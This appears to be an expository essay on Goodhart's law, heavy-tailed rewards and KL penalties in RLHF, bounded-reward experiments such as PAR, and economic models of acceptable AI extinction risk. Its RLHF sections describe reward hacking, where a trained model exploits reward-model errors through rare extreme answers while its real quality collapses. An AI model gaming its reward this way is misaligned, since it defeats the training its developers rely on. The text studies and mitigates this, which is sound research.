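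If G has a floor, it can still fall to that floor. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give an example in which G is at least 0 and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur where G is small. In one version, the average G among options scoring above 100 is about 0.0001. They also find that when G and the error are normally distributed and the error has the smaller variance, stricter selection on M keeps raising G, even if G and the error are correlated.

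### The penalty for leaving the original model

The most familiar use of a learned proxy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict these judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. To keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original one.

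Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. In that case, some model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. It gives answers with enormous rewards on rare occasions and otherwise behaves like the original.

Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising its chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising its chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0003. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, changing one answer in 100,000 can change expected utility by at most 0.00001. "Catastrophic" here means that the model is no better than before training. If true utility had no lower bound,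 the rare answers could do serious harm.

A bounded reward prevents this. In the model that best balances reward against the penalty, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If r lies between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a disastrous answer with an original probability of one in a billion ends up with at most about 1 in 45,000. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 10^43, which is too large to give useful protection.

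The bound must apply to the reward of each answer, as in E[min(x, 9)], rather than to the average reward, as in min(E[x], 9). Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding only the average doesn't work, because a few extreme answers can bring it close to its maximum while barely increasing divergence. They also note that bounding a reward can introduce an error. Profits in stock trading are heavy-tailed, so clipping a trading agent's rewards can give it the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

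They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time and mostly found light ones. They also searched for sequences of text with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. These tests covered small models and could not rule out heavy tails elsewhere. Light tails don't guarantee safety, since their reassuring result about light tails assumes that the errors are independent of true utility, which they think is false in practice.

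Later work has tried changing the penalty as well as the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for the change at 1,000 and 18.4 for the change at a million, so the penalty is now larger for rarer, more extreme answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the average reward for a family of heavy-tailed distributions, though not for power laws like the one in the example. In experiments with artificial heavy tails and attacks on reward models, the new penalty kept the proxy closer to a more trusted reward than KL did. The new penalty also allows the reward to stay unbounded, which matters in cases like stock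 trading.

### Experiments with bounded rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests bounded rewards. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the reward of a reference answer from the reward of the model's answer and takes the sigmoid of the difference. The result lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest at the start of training, when the two answers are about equally good.

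They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model agreed with the human-preference data on about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with the answers it gave before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, and its score on a second benchmark, MT-Bench.

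| Reward used in training | Bounds | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reinforcement learning | – | 50% | 4.56 |
| raw reward | none | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| raw reward, clipped near its running average | both, but they move | 0% | 1.26 |
| logarithm of a sigmoid | ceiling only | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| average of five reward models' weights | none | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
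| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The raw reward kept rising during training while the answers became almost worthless. The two methods that kept rewards between 0 and 1 did best. Clipping failed completely, possibly because its limits rise with the average reward and so never stop the reward from increasing. Averaging reward models worked fairly well, even without a bound on the reward. In a separate comparison, a fixed ceiling such as min(r, 5) and a stronger KL penalty each reduced the damage.

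Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with the raw reward on four base models and a different dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With the raw reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero, and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. With PAR, Gemma2-9B remained stable and Llama3.1-8B kept a win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers from a PAR run. One preferred the trained model in 70% of the pairs and the other in 71.5%, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano, and each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three quarters of the pairs. These ratings broadly support GPT-5-nano's overall results, although the raters were not independent.

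The researchers attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future rewards, because very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. PAR helped less with an algorithm that has no critic. This fits the theory, since the sigmoid doesn't change which of two answers to the same question gets the higher reward, so a machine that perfectly maximised either the original or the transformed reward would choose the same answers. PAR mainly kept the model good for longer, which gave the developers more time to stop training. It did little to improve the best model reached during training.

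## Whether a finite worst case changes decisions about AI risk

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world. If the system's objective is good enough, people's true utility will rise by G compared with the status quo. If the objective is wrong, true utility will fall by L. The government needs to know how small the probability of failure must be for deployment to be worthwhile.

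### The break-even rule

If the probability of failure is p, deployment changes expected utility by (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive exactly when

p < G/(G + L).

If L is 9 times G, the government should deploy only if the risk is below 10%. If L is 1,000 times G, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, and if L is a million times G, about 1 in a million.

Only the ratio of L to G matters, so the choice of zero and unit makes no difference. G and L are amounts of utility, not money or lives, so they already include people's attitudes to risk. Suppose success means the best possible state, with a utility of 1, and failure means the worst, with a utility of 0. If the status quo has a utility of 0.9, the rule permits a risk of failure of up to 10%. But on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, a utility of 0.9 already means that people would accept a risk of up to 10%. People therefore can't use the rule to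 decide how much risk to accept unless they already have a view about how good the present is compared with the alternatives.

Success and failure can each take many forms, so G and L are really averages. An average can be infinite even if every possible outcome is finite, as in the St Petersburg game, and this is where bounds on utility matter:

| Utility has | Average gain, G | Average loss, L | Highest acceptable risk |
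|---|---|---|---|
| a ceiling and a floor | finite | finite | a definite number between 0 and 1 |
| a ceiling only | finite | no limit | falls towards 0 as L grows, and is 0 if L is infinite |
| a floor only | no limit | finite | rises towards 1 as G grows, so that any risk short of certainty is acceptable if G is infinite |
| neither | no limit | no limit | can be anything, and is undefined if both are infinite |

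In the last row, the result depends on which average grows faster. If L always equals G, the limit stays at 50%. If L equals G², the limit falls towards zero as both grow. If both averages are infinite, the expected change in utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Unbounded utility doesn't always cause trouble, because any two finite averages give a definite limit. But a bound guarantees that the averages are finite, whatever probabilities people give to extreme outcomes.

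### What unlimited growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his main model, consumption per person grows by 2% a year without advanced AI. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, which he calls a singularity. But advanced AI also carries a one-time risk of killing everyone as soon as people start using it.

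Jones uses the standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ. He gives death a utility of 0 and adds a constant to the function so that life is better than death. To choose the constant, he assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. He discounts future utility at an effective rate of 2% a year, half of which comes from a 1% annual mortality rate.

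With γ = 2 and present consumption set at 1, the utility of a year with consumption c is 7 − 1/c. Death has a utility of 0, a year at present consumption has a utility of 6, and the upper bound is 7. Consumption would grow even without AI, so the discounted average of future utility under the status quo is 6.5. A singularity would raise it to 7. The gain is 0.5 and the loss from extinction is 6.5, so the highest acceptable risk is 0.5/(0.5 + 6.5), or about 7.1%.

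The same calculation for other cases gives:

| γ | Ceiling | Average utility without AI | Average with 10% growth | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | Acceptable risk for a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7 | 11 | 36% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.83 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones's own figure in the first row is 35% because he uses γ = 1.01 in that calculation. The difference comes from the ceiling on utility. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption adds only half a unit to a status quo worth 6.5. Utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling when γ = 1, so a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

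In a simpler model, he lets people choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year. If each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction, people with logarithmic utility should run it for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they shouldn't run it at all, even with logarithmic utility.

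The acceptable risk also depends on how rich a person already is, because a poorer person's utility is further below the same upper bound. With γ = 2, someone with half of average consumption should accept a risk of about 14% in exchange for a singularity, while someone with twice the average should accept only about 3.6%.

A reader on LessWrong, commenting on *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, thought the paper unlikely to persuade anyone. The reader argued that if bounded utility means people don't care much about enormously wonderful or terrible futures, then of course they won't give up much to reach or avoid them. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the paper's numerical results are still informative, because Jones takes the value of life from choices people make about ordinary risks, and γ from the range that economists commonly use.

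### Longer lives

Jones's ceiling applies to each year of life, so it doesn't limit the utility of a whole life. If AI also halves the mortality rate, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk for a singularity then increases from 7.1% to 30% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 27% with γ = 3. Extra years of life don't have the diminishing returns that make extra consumption almost worthless.

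Lower discounting makes this effect much stronger. In one of Jones's examples with γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged and 91% if it halves mortality. To rule out such gambles, a ceiling would have to apply to the utility of whole lives, or of the whole future.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could reduce their mortality to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence increases their life expectancy if the risk of immediate death is below 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

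The 97% figure comes from valuing every extra year equally. If t more years instead have a utility of 1 − e^(−t/20), forty years provide 86% of the highest possible utility, and the acceptable risk falls to about 14%. Bostrom also considers diminishing returns, but his power function has no upper bound. Applied to this choice without discounting, it lowers the acceptable risk only to about 93%.

Bostrom's more detailed models include discounting, improvements in safety and the option to wait. Under many of their parameter settings, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. He leaves future generations to later work and says that the models don't by themselves imply any particular policy.

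### How close the present is to the best outcome

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do a calculation similar to Jones's and find that people should accept far less risk. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without AI, and allow for up to 40% with it. With growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and relative risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about 1 in 87,000. With risk aversion of 1.5, it is 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.)

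These three papers all give extinction a utility of 0, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of the status quo's value to the value of success:

| Calculation | Status quo as a share of success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 40 years against 1,400 | 2.9% | 97% |
| Jones, singularity, γ = 2 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Jones, singularity, γ = 3 | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, risk aversion of 2 | 99.999% | 0.001% |

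In the last row, utility today is already close to its upper bound. Growiec and Prettner assume that a year of consuming only the minimum needed to survive has the same utility as death. The figures in their table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, which is hard to believe. If the ratio were 100, the acceptable risk would be about 0.5%, nearly 500 times higher.

Growiec and Prettner also consider risk aversion of 0.7, at which utility has no upper bound. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, success has infinite value and the status quo has finite value, so any extinction risk below 100% is acceptable. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the status quo also has infinite value, and they list the acceptable risk as "not defined". Extinction then destroys infinite value even though each year's utility has a floor of 0, because such a floor limits the total loss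 only if the status quo has finite value.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Hubinger's estimate also isn't a forecast for any single decision to deploy a system. If we use 10% as the probability of failure anyway, people who agree on it can still disagree about whether to take the risk. It is too high for a singularity in Jones's model with γ = 2 or 3, but acceptable if AI also halves mortality, and it is far below Bostrom's 97%.

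### Why a floor may matter little

A finite loss can be large enough to rule out deployment. At a 10% risk of failure, any loss more than nine times the gain rules it out. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a singularity adds 0.5 and extinction subtracts 6.5, which is 13 times as much, so making the loss even larger wouldn't change the decision.

The acceptable risk can also be small for incomplete objectives, including the catastrophic proxies that Cross and colleagues study. If the status quo is most of the way to the ceiling of true utility and failure takes it close to the floor, the loss is close to the full range, so only a small risk is acceptable.

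The risk also can't be measured finely enough for some of the differences between bounds to matter. If a system could be tested in independent trials that resembled deployment, it would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million for a rate below 1 in a million. Nobody can run even one realistic trial of human extinction, so in practice a government would refuse deployment whether its limit was 1 in a million or zero.

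Physical limits also suggest that the worst case is finite, because a finite amount of matter and energy can support only so many people for so long and can do only so much harm to them. Growiec and Prettner similarly say of gains that output can't physically become infinite in finite time. If every attribute has a physical minimum, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the real loss from an incomplete objective is finite even if utility has no floor.

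If the worst possible loss is finite, some risk of it is acceptable, but that risk may be much too low to change the decision. If the loss is 10^30 times the gain, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 10^30, and no evidence about an AI system could show that the risk was so small.

Physical limits also protect a decision only to the extent that people are sure of them. If someone whose utility has no floor gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to physics allowing unlimited numbers of victims, that possibility can dominate their expected loss or make it infinite. A floor on utility keeps the expected loss finite whatever the laws of physics are, although a very low floor would still let such possibilities dominate.

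### Paying to reduce the risk

Besides refusing to deploy AI, people can pay to make it safer. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on safety. US government agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US output per person.

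How much people should actually spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's main example assumes:

- a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years
- that spending can remove at most half of the risk
- that spending a full year's national output would remove half of that removable part
- relative risk aversion of 2, and no value placed on future generations.

The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best spending level falls to 8.3% of output. If people also value one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5%.

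Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the parameters varied, with the initial risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. These results depend on the loss being finite. If extinction were infinitely bad, some spending would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the risk at all.

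We can calculate what happens in Jones's main example as the loss from extinction grows and everything else stays the same:

| Loss from extinction, compared with Jones's figure | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| the same | 16% |
| 10 times as large | 40% |
| 1,000 times as large | 77% |
| 1,000,000 times as large | 98.5% |

The last policy would leave people with 1.5% of their income for a decade to cut a 1% risk by at most half. As the loss grows further, the best share of income to give up approaches 100%.

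In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes. But they think one prominent argument from the value of future generations goes too far, because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that democratic governments can't base their policies on it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending, and Jones's results also support this. The case for spending a substantial share of output on safety therefore doesn't depend on assuming that the possible loss is unlimited, and is easier to defend without that assumption.

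### When doing nothing is also risky

An unlimited loss doesn't always favour stopping AI. Bostrom points out that the status quo carries its own risks, and that advanced AI might reduce some of them. Suppose that without AI there is a probability q of a catastrophe that causes the same loss L, and that a successful AI would prevent it. Deployment is then worthwhile if

p < (G + qL)/(G + L).

With q = 5% and L = 9G, the highest acceptable risk rises from 10% to 14.5%. As L grows without limit, it approaches 5%, not zero. The government should choose whichever option has the lower risk of catastrophe and ignore every other gain or cost.

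If the risk of an unlimited loss is 4.9% with AI and 5% without it, reducing that risk would justify deploying AI at any price. If the two numbers were swapped, it would justify stopping AI at any price. The decision would depend on a difference of 0.1 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the two risks nearly that accurately. With a finite loss, such a small difference matters less, and the government can also consider how much each option would cost, whom it would help and whether waiting would reduce the risk.

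### Outcomes worse than extinction

In all the economic calculations above, failure means everyone dies. But an incomplete objective could instead leave people alive in terrible conditions, and in that case it matters much more whether true utility has a floor.

In Jones's formula with γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. This equals the utility of death when consumption is a seventh of its present level, and it is −93 when consumption is 1% of that level. If failure left people alive at 1% indefinitely, the acceptable risk for a singularity would fall from 7.1% to 0.5%. Jones doesn't use the formula this way, and it would be unwise to. A seventh of American consumption is about $5,700 a year, and billions of people who live on less don't find life worthless. But the example shows that a model's worst case may be moderate only because its author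 chose extinction as the worst outcome.

To see how much this choice matters, let the status quo have a utility of 0, success 1 and extinction −1. If every failure means extinction, the acceptable risk is 50%. Now suppose that 1% of failures lead to something worse, with a utility of −D:

| Utility of the worse outcome | Average loss from failure | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (no worse than extinction) | 1 | 50% |
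| −100 | 1.99 | 33% |
| −10,000 | 101 | 1% |
| −1,000,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% |

If utility has no floor, D can be as large as we like, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero as D grows, even though 99% of failures are no worse than extinction. A floor at −100 keeps the acceptable risk at 33% or higher unless outcomes worse than extinction become more likely.

The positions of extinction and the status quo within the range therefore matter as much as the existence of a floor. Suppose utility ranges from 0 to 1 and success has a utility of 1. If the status quo is at 0.9 and extinction is at 0, people should accept up to a 10% risk of extinction. If extinction is instead at 0.8, because most of the range below it consists of worse fates, they should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction but still only a 10% risk of the worst fate. If the status quo is at 0.1 and extinction is at 0, they should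 accept up to a 90% risk of extinction, because nearly all the utility people could have lies in the future.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that concentrating only on existential risk would be justified if likely futures fell into two groups by value, but that people can also improve the long-term future in many other ways. A low ceiling on utility roughly restores that two-way split. In Jones's model with γ = 2, average utility is 6.83 with 10% growth and 7 with infinite consumption, so the choice between good futures hardly matters compared with avoiding extinction. Similarly, a floor on utility just below extinction makes the worst fates only slightly worse than extinction.

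A utility floor just below extinction would make decisions about AI easier, since people could estimate the risk of extinction and largely ignore the small chance of something worse. But it would also imply that a world full of tortured people is hardly worse than an empty one. Anyone who rejects that needs a much lower floor, and for them the probability of outcomes worse than extinction could matter more than the probability of extinction.
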